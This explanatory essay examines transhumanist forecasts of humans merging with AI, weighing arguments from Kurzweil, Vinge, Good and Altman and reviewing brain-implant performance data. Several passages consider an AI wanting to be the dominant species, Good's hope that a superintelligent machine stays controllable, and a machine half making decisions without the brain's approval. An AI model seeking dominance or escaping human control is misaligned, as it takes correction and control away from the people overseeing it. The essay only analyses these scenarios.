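# Merging Human and Machine Intelligence, and Whether Superintelligence Is Beyond Human Comprehension

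## What merging, superintelligence and the singularity mean

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind. Many transhumanists also expect humanity to merge with the machines it builds, and the resulting intelligence to exceed anything people can now grasp. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) describes a mostly American and secular movement that grew alongside Silicon Valley and has two different projects. One aims to modify and enhance the body. The other starts from the idea that a mind is fundamentally a pattern of information, which a computer could run as well as a brain can. Hopes for the closest kinds of merging depend on that idea.

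Merging means joining human and machine thinking so closely that they work as one mind. Writers apply the word to electrodes in the brain, to a copy of the brain that runs entirely on a computer, and sometimes to a person who works well with a desktop computer. Readers learn almost nothing from a forecast of merging unless they know which of these the forecaster means.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. A computer program, an enhanced brain or some mixture of the two could qualify.

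"Singularity" has two main meanings that are easy to confuse. For Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, it is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier models of the future useless. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, it is the point at which people merge with AI. The two could happen separately, since a computer that nobody had merged with could bring about Vinge's singularity, and people could in principle merge with machines without making the future harder to predict. The word comes from mathematics, where it describes a point such as x = 0 for the function 1/x, which grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Neither Vinge's meaning nor Kurzweil's requires anything to become infinite. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) states that growth rates will stay finite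 and will only look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

### A short lineage

The word "transhumanism" did not refer to machines when it came into use. Julian Huxley, in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), wanted a word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The essay mentions no computers or implants. Huxley, a biologist, instead proposed education, a better social environment, limits on population growth and techniques for developing the inner life. As Farman points out, Huxley and his circle speculated freely elsewhere about space travel and reproductive technology (Huxley was also a eugenicist), so he presumably left such technology out on purpose.

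The idea of joining people with machines had a separate origin and came with much less talk of transcendence. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) borrowed the biologists' word for two dissimilar organisms that live in close union. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, since the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He hoped that brains and computers would soon depend on each other in a similar way and would together think as no human brain ever had. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work between decisions.

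Licklider had little evidence that this would help. In 1957 he logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, such as by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that people might have 15 years to use symbiosis before then, or 10, or 500.

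The British statistician I. J. Good described the machine that would end the interim. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is essentially the definition of superintelligence given above, except that Good restricted it to machines. The machine has to surpass any single person, which is easier than surpassing humanity working together. It also has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, which can be checked one activity at a time, without a common scale of intelligence for machines and people. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and he called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival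 depended on building the first such machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good left open what would happen to humans. One answer was that they would move into the machines. Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), took this idea from science fiction, according to Farman, and wrote in 1972 of storing personalities in electronic data banks. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave another answer in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). His robots of the 2040s are humanity's "evolutionary heirs", which learn human skills, share human goals and carry on from there. This is inheritance rather than merging, because the humans do not become the robots.

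*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave "singularity" the meaning that most later writers start from. Vinge had used the word in print ten years earlier, and he found an earlier use in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had talked of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

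Kurzweil made merging central to the idea of the Singularity. *The Six Epochs* describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology, after which no distinction between human and machine remains. The merger is the fifth of six stages in a history that runs from the first atoms to an intelligent universe. Kurzweil repeated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). As quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". He calls merging with superintelligent AI "a means to a higher end", which is a life not cut short by death, in which people act according to their values.

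### Vinge's four routes

Vinge saw four ways in which science might produce a mind greater than human:

1. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
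4. Biology might improve the natural human intellect.

Only the last three routes involve people. Better biology would make a person cleverer without joining them to anything. The network route makes people parts of something larger, which may or may not benefit any one of them much. Intimate interfaces, one of the four routes, are what most people picture when they hear that humanity will merge with AI.

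Vinge grouped networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, which means raising people's intellectual abilities with tools, networks or implants rather than building a separate AI. He thought amplification was very likely easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but admitted that it was not. Amplified individuals could form "a rather sinister elite", and they would have a competitiveness evolved over millions of years that a machine built from scratch might lack.

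### Degrees of merging

The ways of joining a person to a machine run from loose to tight.

1. Reliance on a tool. The person thinks with the help of a device and can put it down. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a Ph.D. with a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. Some philosophers hold that a tool is already part of a person's mind if the person uses it in the right way (the thesis of the extended mind), and on that view merging started long ago.

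2. A working team. Person and machine divide a task and respond to each other as they go. Licklider's symbiosis belongs here in spite of its language about tight coupling, because everything still passes through the eyes and the hands. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit mixed teams, to see whether a human could make something even better out of a program that already beat nearly everyone.

3. An implant. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. The brain stays whole and the device adds to it. Vinge had in mind modest links for stroke patients as well as far more ambitious ones. Kurzweil's version is billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain.

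4. Replacement of brain tissue. Artificial parts take over work that neurons used to do, so that taking the parts out again would no longer give back the original brain. The line between this and an implant may be hard to find in practice. Kurzweil argues that biological intelligence has a fixed capacity while the machine part at least doubles in power each year, so the machine part will end up predominating even if nobody removes a single neuron.

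5. Emulation. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer. Kurzweil compares the mind to an image file, which looks the same whether it sits on a floppy disk or a flash drive. He leaves open how fine the copy has to be, and expects researchers to spend much of the next two decades finding out.

The degrees of merging differ most in how reversible they are. Someone who regrets relying on a tool can stop using it. Removing an implant may require surgery, but the person still has their original brain. With replacement or emulation, that brain may not survive.

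Kurzweil sometimes uses "merging" to describe a civilisation combining with its technology, which fits none of the five degrees because they concern individual people. He writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come out of a civilisation that already consists of people and machines together. Under that usage, Moravec's robot heirs would also count as a merger, and the forecast could come true without any individual merging with a machine.

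### Three claims, two of which pull against each other

The transhumanist forecast contains three claims: humanity will merge with its machines, the result lies beyond present comprehension, and intelligence is a single quantity that could increase without limit or reach a maximum. The third claim usually goes unstated. A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. For example, Good's machine does not require a merger, and a mind with a modest implant could still be comprehensible.

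The third claim appears mostly in the way writers multiply intelligence. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today, and then makes them a million times more intelligent. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for The Times of Israel, quotes Kurzweil's 2005 definition of the singularity, in which merging with machines increases human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". These factors make sense only if intelligence can be measured as a quantity. Kurzweil offers some countable quantities, such as operations per second and connections between neurons, but he also grants that neither brain size nor computer capacity is the sole determinant of intelligence.

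The idea of merging is in tension with the claim that the outcome is incomprehensible, because people who make that claim tend also to describe the outcome, and often to recommend it. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come up against "an opaque wall across the future", with the unknowable behind it. Yet in the same essay he described that future in some detail, including minds that communicate at bandwidths far above speech, selves that people can copy and merge, and lifetimes as long as the universe allows. He was more careful about whether any of this would be good. He listed human extinction among the possibilities and concluded that the new era was too different to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil.

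Kurzweil is less guarded. In *Reinventing humanity* he writes that people will combine their brain power with computer power to think and create "in ways we can scarcely even contemplate today". Yet *The Six Epochs* assures readers that this future civilisation will in many ways be more exemplary of what people regard as human than the present one is. Kurzweil noticed the tension between these claims. He replies that seeing past the event horizon (the boundary around a black hole, from behind which no light escapes) is "difficult, although not impossible", since people have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life on the other side. This is reasonable, but it considerably weakens the claim that the future is incomprehensible. He also suggests that the limit is temporary, because merging will itself improve people's ability to understand. If so, the outcome is hard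 to understand only for people who have not yet merged, but that includes everyone now deciding whether to merge.

Some people inside the movement have seen the same conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted views of the singularity into three schools, which the forum LessWrong matches to Kurzweil (accelerating change), Vinge (the event horizon) and Good (the intelligence explosion). On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon view, which holds that nobody can predict what a mind better than their own will do.

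Vinge had by then put forward a milder version. In a 1998 summary that the economist Robin Hanson passed on to a mailing list (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*), Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Someone who believes this can still forecast what happens after the singularity, but with less confidence than usual.

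## The argument that humanity will merge with its machines

Few people who forecast merging set out the whole case in one place. Assembled from its main advocates, it has four premises:

1. Computing improves exponentially and will go on doing so for decades.
2. The brain's capacity is fixed, so in any combination of brain and machine the machine part comes to dominate.
3. Competition makes abstention futile, because anyone who holds back loses to someone who does not.
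4. Merging is better than the alternative, in which people and machines become rivals.

The first two premises are Kurzweil's and the third is Vinge's. The fourth comes from Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, and from Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink. The conclusion is that humanity will merge with its machines, by about 2045 in Kurzweil's version. The fourth premise gives people a reason to want the merger, which is weaker than a reason to expect it.

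### Premise 1: computing improves exponentially

Kurzweil bases this premise on the law he proposes in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which treats biological evolution and technology as one continuous process with two kinds of positive feedback. First, the products of each stage help to build the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so capability grows exponentially. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate itself rises. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and a new one replaces it. His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He counts it as the fifth such method, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted 49 twentieth-century machines and found that computing speed per dollar doubled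 every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

He fits this into a history of the universe in six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before. In the first four, information is stored in atoms and molecules (physics and chemistry), then DNA (biology), then patterns of neurons (brains), and then hardware and software (technology). In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the universe.

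The first four epochs summarise the past, while the last two are forecasts. The pattern would continue equally well if machines carried on without people, so it gives no particular reason to expect merging. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects the fifth epoch to begin when an AI passes the Turing test, meaning that judges cannot tell it from a human in a text conversation. An AI could pass this test without being connected to anyone's brain.

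The figures for computing are much more solid. Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he gives elsewhere in the book.

It does not match *The Six Epochs*, which gave a doubling time of about a year in 2005 and said that growth in the growth rate would shorten that time further. Yearly doubling for 18 years would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 262,000, which is 23 times the actual increase. The 2024 book also says that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Combining that figure with the actual increase since 2005 gives an average doubling time of about 20 months between 1959 and 2005. Growth has therefore accelerated over the long run, but only mildly, and a plain exponential describes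 the last sixty years fairly well.

Independent measurements of AI hardware are a little less favourable. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied the chips that firms most often use for AI, from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a chip can access its data, took more than three years to double. Launch prices also rose, doubling about every five years, which suggests that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled roughly every two years. This rough calculation covers one company's chips, whereas Kurzweil plots the best value available from any machine.

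Can this go on? Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technological trends, has argued for two decades that it cannot. His alternative to the exponential is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here M is the final ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the formula reduces to a pure exponential, so someone with only early data cannot tell the two curves apart. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates that the exponential overshoots the S-curve by 15 per cent once growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that every exponential ends, but he thinks new methods will postpone the end until long after the Singularity. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve.

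Modis is surely right that growth has a ceiling, but his attempt to locate it failed. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) rightly objected that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes, but he then used the idea himself. From the history of world population, American oil production and Moore's law, he concluded that the ceiling is less than 100 times higher than the knee. If the knee was in 2005, computing per dollar passed that limit in about 2014 on Kurzweil's figures. The knee could be placed later, but then the method predicts very little.

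Kurzweil's longer trend, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, has a worse problem with its data. His charts plot the time from each key event to the next against how long ago the event happened. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall roughly on a straight line. To show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The data came from two articles by Modis, who has been frank about their quality. One list consisted of his own guesses. Another had no dates, so he filled them in himself. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class, and the fifteenth was the average of 13 of the others.

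Better lists would not entirely fix the chart. The next event on a list has already happened, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age. This alone forces every point to lie on or below a diagonal line that slopes down towards today. People also know the recent past in more detail and tend to list more events from it. A scholar in 1500 who listed great events would probably have found that they became more frequent towards 1500.

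A fairer test is whether new milestones have arrived on time. In 2006, Modis calculated that if the exponential held, the next milestone after the Internet (which he dated to 1995) would come in about 2008, and milestones would arrive every six months by 2020. His own S-curve put the first post-Internet milestone in 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as that milestone and dates it to 2023. He expects the next cluster of milestones in about 2050 and suspects that transformative change is close to its peak.

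This result counts against the exponential, but Modis's list has much the same weaknesses as Kurzweil's. He concedes that choosing milestones is subjective, treats them all as equally important, and fits a curve with three adjustable numbers to 13 points. If such lists can support both runaway growth and a slowdown, they should be treated as weak evidence for either.

Kurzweil grants that computing power only enables intelligence, and the history of neural networks is good evidence that it does at least that. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early single-layer network, told the teenage Kurzweil that adding layers would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt had not tried it. Networks with many layers needed more computing power than anyone could afford until the 2010s, and Kurzweil calculates that computing per dollar rose 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. In his 2017 blog post *The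 Merge*, Altman wrote that the most surprising thing he had learned at OpenAI was how closely AI breakthroughs followed increases in computing power. The pace of AI since then has mostly supported both Kurzweil and Altman.

But merging also requires progress in neuroscience, where Kurzweil's forecasts have done much worse. In 2005 he expected that within two decades people would understand in detail how every region of the brain works. Neuroscientists are nowhere near that. His record on other subjects is mixed too. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, an online community checked 105 predictions he made in 1999 for 2019, and judged 24 per cent accurate and 67 per cent false. Many of his predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so some of his misses were errors of timing. This gives some support to the view that merging will happen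 eventually, but not to the 2045 date.

### Premise 2: biology is fixed, so the machine part dominates

Calling biological intelligence fixed is a slight exaggeration. Kurzweil himself expects biotechnology to improve the brain, and Altman expects genetic enhancement. But a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections, and evolution took around 100,000 years to add each cubic inch of brain. Even large biological improvements would soon be negligible compared with something that doubles every 16 months.

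Kurzweil forecasts that in the 2030s the non-biological parts of people's minds will provide "thousands of times more cognitive capacity" than the biological parts. By 2045, he expects people to have extended their minds many millions-fold. Here these multiples refer only to computing capacity, which leaves open what it would mean for a mind to be a million times greater. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes almost exactly ten doublings, or a little over 13 years at 16 months each. If the machine part has r times the capacity of the brain, the brain's share of the whole is 1/(1 + r), so over those 13 years it falls from 0.1 per cent to 0.0001 per cent.

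The dates are barely consistent. To reach a millionfold extension by 2045, people would need a thousandfold extension by about 2032. If computing per dollar doubles every two years instead, as the chip data suggest, the ten doublings from a thousandfold to a millionfold take 20 years, so people would have needed the thousandfold extension in 2025.

Suppose the machine part grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper. If it has a thousand times the brain's capacity in 2032, then by the same arithmetic the two were equal in about 2018, when nobody had such a machine part. Kurzweil can avoid this difficulty because he imagines people connecting their brains to a cloud of computers that already exists, so they would gain the capacity all at once. But then the merger would not be gradual for the person undergoing it, who would go from entirely biological to 99.9 per cent machine on being connected,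 or soon afterwards.

Even if only a millionth of a mind's capacity is biological, the person may have merged with a machine rather than been replaced by one, because a small part can control a large whole. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 newsletter essay in favour of merging, imagines every person as the chief executive of a vast organisation of AIs. The boss of a company with a million employees does about a millionth of the work but may still decide what the company does. Similarly, "merger" seems a fair word if the biological part sets the goals and can veto the results.

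The trouble is that the two parts would run at very different speeds. Kurzweil puts neural processing at several hundred cycles per second and digital processing at several billion, a ratio of about ten million to one. The machine part would lose nearly all of this advantage if it waited for the brain to approve every step, but if it didn't wait, it would make nearly all the decisions itself and the brain would learn of them afterwards. As a compromise, the brain might decide only the large questions, as chief executives do. But the machine part would have to choose which questions were large and how to present them, and because the brain would depend on it entirely for this, the brain would have less control than its role suggests.

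Kurzweil would answer that the machine part is also the person. That is a claim about personal survival, and we cannot settle it with arithmetic. Without that claim, the premise that biological capacity is fixed while machine capacity grows does not support merging in particular. The premise is true today of a person and a data centre that have nothing to do with each other, and it would equally support an argument that machines will leave people behind.

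### Premise 3: competition makes abstention futile

Vinge argued in his 1993 essay that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands and fears the danger. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only hands them to its rivals.

This is the logic of an arms race. If each of two rivals does better by adopting a technology, whatever the other does, both will adopt it, even if both would prefer a world without it. To avoid this, they would need an agreement that each side can check and enforce, so the premise depends on how hard that would be.

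Hyperdimensional argues that firmly limiting AI would be extremely hard, because software costs nothing to copy and governments would have to commit to using force anywhere in the world to police its distribution. The other options in the essay are to put every AI data centre under some global institution or to destroy them all. The author expects humanity to "roll the dice" instead, and thinks that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with what follows.

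This may overstate the difficulty of restraining AI. Training and running AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and governments can control chips more easily than code. The United States already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Its aim is to hold back rivals rather than to share in restraint, but the policy shows that a government can have some control over the hardware. Nuclear power is another precedent. Modis notes that its share of the world's energy grew unusually fast in the 1970s, and that this growth then slowed considerably under pressure from environmentalists. He attributes this to a hidden tendency of societies to regulate themselves. That explanation is speculative, but the slowdown did happen to a technology of obvious strategic value. Still, it was only a slowdown, and Vinge could reply that a delay is all anyone can hope for.

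Altman put the point about inevitability more strongly than Vinge did. The merge "probably cannot be stopped", he wrote in 2017, because "scientific advancement eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it". This cannot be right as a general principle. The laws of physics permit both a future in which everyone merges with machines and one in which people ban merging for good. They cannot both happen, so physical possibility is not enough to make something inevitable. Altman himself makes an exception, "unless we destroy ourselves first". Even if engineers are bound to build good brain implants eventually, it does not follow that most people will get one.

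A more serious difficulty is that competition rewards whatever works best, whether or not it includes a person. Vinge's argument is about automation. If a company can choose between an AI and an employee joined to the same AI, it will pay for the employee only if the employee adds something. The previous premise implies that the employee's contribution shrinks every year. Competition may push people to merge while the brain still contributes a lot, and later replace them with AI alone.

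The brain might keep some advantage over AI. Hyperdimensional points out that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to write it down, and that a close link between brain and machine might let AI draw on it. This could make merging valuable for a time, but it is a lasting reason to keep the person involved only if the AI never learns the same things itself.

### Premise 4: merging beats rivalry

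In *The Merge*, Altman argued that if two species both want something that only one can have, "in this case, to be the dominant species on the planet and beyond", they will come into conflict. It would be better to have one team, whose members all care about everyone else's well-being. He therefore thought that a merge was probably the best case. Otherwise, people might become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do.)

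The conflict in this argument depends on the AI wanting to dominate. People compete for dominance because they evolved to, but developers have some influence over what an AI wants, and an AI that did not want to rule would give people no reason to merge in self-defence. If the AI does want to rule and is strong enough to do so, it is unclear why it would agree to merge, or why sharing its hardware with people would change its aims. Altman's proposal would prevent conflict because everyone on the team cares about everyone else, but belonging to one species has not been enough to make humans care about each other in that way.

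He also used the word "merge" very loosely. People might plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or they "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. If that counts, merging is easy to predict but offers little protection, because a chatbot's friend still belongs to a separate species with separate interests. The tightest forms of merging would do more to remove the rivalry, but they bring back the problem of the shrinking brain, since a biological part that contributes a millionth of the capacity and rarely decides anything is close to being a bootloader.

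Musk's case has more to do with keeping up. He has argued for years that AI will leave people behind unless they get a much faster connection to computers, which Neuralink hopes eventually to provide. But even if engineers could build a perfect link, it would have limited value as a way of keeping up. If an AI had a million times the capacity of a brain, a person joined to an identical AI would be ahead of it by one part in a million, or behind it if coordinating the two halves took any effort. The person would keep up only because the AI supplied nearly all the capacity. That may well be better than being left behind, especially for someone who wants to share in what AI makes possible, but it would still be a weak competitive position.

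In both arguments, the only alternatives to merging are that people lose to AI or disappear, which leaves out several other possible futures. AI could remain separate from people and under their control, as a very capable tool. People and independent AIs could coexist under laws and institutions, as states and companies of very unequal power do now. Or people could decide not to build AI beyond some level. Each of these may be unstable or unlikely, and the competition argument is a real reason to worry about the last one. But an advocate of merging has to show that they are unstable or unlikely, and Altman does not attempt this in his post.

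Altman now talks about one of the omitted futures, in which AI remains a tool. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants "to build tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". In 2017 he called it a failure of imagination to think that people would never build things smarter than themselves, and described future AIs as humanity's descendants. The new aim is also in tension with his view at the time that the merge probably could not be stopped.

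It is harder to tell whether he has changed his mind about merging. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article for The Nation, reads the May statement as an attempt to calm people who fear for their jobs, and contrasts it with Altman's earlier remarks. In 2016, for example, Altman told The New Yorker that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud. A tool that augments people is also compatible with the looser kinds of merging. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. The clearest change is that he now presents the outcome as something an AI company can choose.

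### Who would get to merge

All four premises refer to "humanity" or "people" as if everyone would face the same choice, which Torres thinks is obviously false. Torres argues that rich technologists will own the computers on which digital minds run and will never let the masses in. On this view, they already live in gated communities and build bunkers, and they see a digital afterlife as an escape from a world they are damaging. If this is right, the forecast fails as a statement about humanity, even if a few thousand people do merge.

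Much of this is a guess about motives, and transhumanists usually reply that prices will fall. Kurzweil's example, as The New Republic reports it, is the smartphone, which began as a luxury and spread to much of the world. The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every 16 months, something that costs a million dollars today will cost about a thousand dollars after ten halvings, or a little over 13 years. A company that sells merging would then have good reason to sell it widely, whatever its founders think of ordinary people.

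However, by the time the same ten doublings let an ordinary person afford the thousandfold extension that the rich bought 13 years earlier, the rich can buy a millionfold one for their original budget. Falling prices give everyone more capacity but leave the ratio between rich and ordinary buyers unchanged. This hardly matters with phones, because an expensive phone is not a thousand times more useful than a cheap one. It would matter a great deal if extra capacity brought power over other people, as Vinge feared when he warned about an elite of amplified humans.

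Price is also only one barrier. Brain surgery does not get cheaper as fast as chips do. Torres's question about ownership still applies even if the service is free, since a person whose mind runs mostly on someone else's computers depends on the owner. The New Republic criticises Kurzweil for showing little suspicion of the states and companies that would own those computers. Governments also already decide who may buy the best hardware, so countries that are denied it cannot catch up by waiting for prices to fall. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that American export rules left a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted chips and those anyone can buy, and that recent changes to the rules could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

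Hyperdimensional raises the opposite problem, that people may be pressured to merge. The author hopes people will be able to refuse for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but doubts that markets alone will protect that option. If merged people do better work, employers will prefer them, and refusing to merge could become as great a disadvantage as refusing to learn to read. So the same technology could shut out people who cannot pay for it and put heavy pressure on people who can pay but would rather not merge.

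## Brain-computer interfaces and how much information they carry

Most advocates of merging have a brain implant in mind. Kurzweil's proposed link between the brain and a cloud of computers is the most ambitious version. The closest existing devices are the implants that surgeons now place in paralysed patients, which restore lost abilities. To support the argument for merging, an implant would have to meet the harder goal of moving information between a brain and a computer faster than healthy eyes, ears, hands and mouths already do.

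### From neuron to cursor

Implants that read the brain use electrodes to detect neurons' electrical activity. Ashlee Vance describes in LIFE magazine how a surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull in January 2024 so that Neuralink's robot could sew very fine threads laced with electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. An electrode close to a neuron can pick up its spikes, the electrical pulses of about a millisecond that neurons use to signal each other. An electrode farther away picks up only a field potential, the blurred sum of many neurons' activity.

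Software then cuts the recording into windows of a few hundredths of a second and counts the spikes on each electrode. This gives a list of numbers, x, which a decoder converts into an intended action. The simplest decoder for a cursor is a linear formula:

v = Wx + b

Here v is the cursor's velocity, and W and b are weights that differ from person to person. To find them, engineers ask the user to try to move the cursor towards a series of targets, then choose the weights that best predict where the targets were. Newer decoders replace the formula with a neural network, which engineers train in much the same way. The user also learns to correct the cursor, for example by trying to push it right when it drifts left.

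Speech implants follow the same steps. The electrodes record from areas that control the muscles of speech while the user tries to talk. The decoder usually estimates which sounds the user is attempting, and a language model then works out the most likely words. *Efficient end-to-end brain-to-text decoding* (Roth, 2026) describes a single system trained to turn brain signals directly into sentences, which got 10.33 per cent of the words wrong. Both designs fill in part of the sentence using learned patterns of language, so a fluent sentence may not have come entirely from the user's brain.

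A decoder also becomes less accurate over time because the signals from individual neurons shift and get noisier. Antipov (2026) writes in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, a Russian news report, that Neuralink addressed this by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users needed only ten minutes of calibration a week, down from ten minutes a day.

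### What patients can do with implants

Researchers often score cursor control by asking the user to click on whichever square of a grid lights up. If the grid has N squares and the user makes C correct and E wrong selections in t seconds, the bit rate is:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

The best result so far is 11.32 bits per second, which Antipov reports for one Neuralink participant in October 2026. On a grid of 900 squares, where each correct click carries about 9.8 bits, that would be a little over one correct click per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives a range of 8 to 10 bits per second for able-bodied people using a mouse, and reports that another participant passed 10 within a week of starting.

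In 2017, three patients in a Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The best rate has therefore roughly tripled in nine years, doubling about every five and a half years. Over the same period, Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months would multiply computing per dollar by about 100. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but brain-computer interfaces have clearly improved much more slowly than computers.

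The hardware is still delicate. Some of Arbaugh's threads retracted from the brain in the weeks after surgery, leaving him with fewer working electrodes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Even so, he went on to play chess and video games with the implant. In the second patient, 39 per cent of the electrodes worked. Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026, up from 12 the previous September, according to a Reuters report that Human Progress quotes.

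Speech implants have recently improved more in accuracy than in speed. In 2023, a Stanford team decoded one patient's attempted speech at 62 words per minute and got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. The same year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words per minute with another patient. Both teams' figures come from 江流川 (2026), *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. In October 2026, Neuralink announced 75 words per minute with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, about a quarter of Stanford's error rate.

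Neuralink's figures come from one participant's first week, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The participant has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control. The software's vocabulary was 125,000 words, as at Stanford. The company plans to enrol about six people, and the trial's main measure is safety over 12 months. Neuralink has not said whether 75 words per minute was an average or a peak. It also has not said whether the participant was talking freely, which matters because set sentences are easier to decode than conversation.

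An implant from the University of California, Davis, has a much longer record of daily use. Cassella (2026), in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*, reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS and can move almost no part of his body, now speaks through it in a version of his own voice. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, adds that he works full time and needs no researchers present. 江流川 reports that he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced over 180,000 sentences, which works out to more than six hours a day and about 47 sentences an hour. He is only one patient, but this is good evidence that an implant can be part of ordinary life.

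### Why writing is harder than reading

The interfaces described so far carry information out of the brain. An implant can also put information in by sending small currents through its electrodes, which make nearby neurons fire.

An implant that reads brain activity can tolerate a lot of imprecision. Its electrodes can sit next to almost any neurons in the right area, and the decoder will learn what their activity means. If the decoder makes a mistake, the user sees it and tries again. When an implant writes to the brain, the brain has to do the decoding, and engineers cannot retrain a brain as they would software. A current also tends to excite whatever is close to the electrode. In the eye, for example, neighbouring neurons of different types carry different information about the same spot of an image, so a pulse that fires all of them at once produces a combination that natural vision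 never would.

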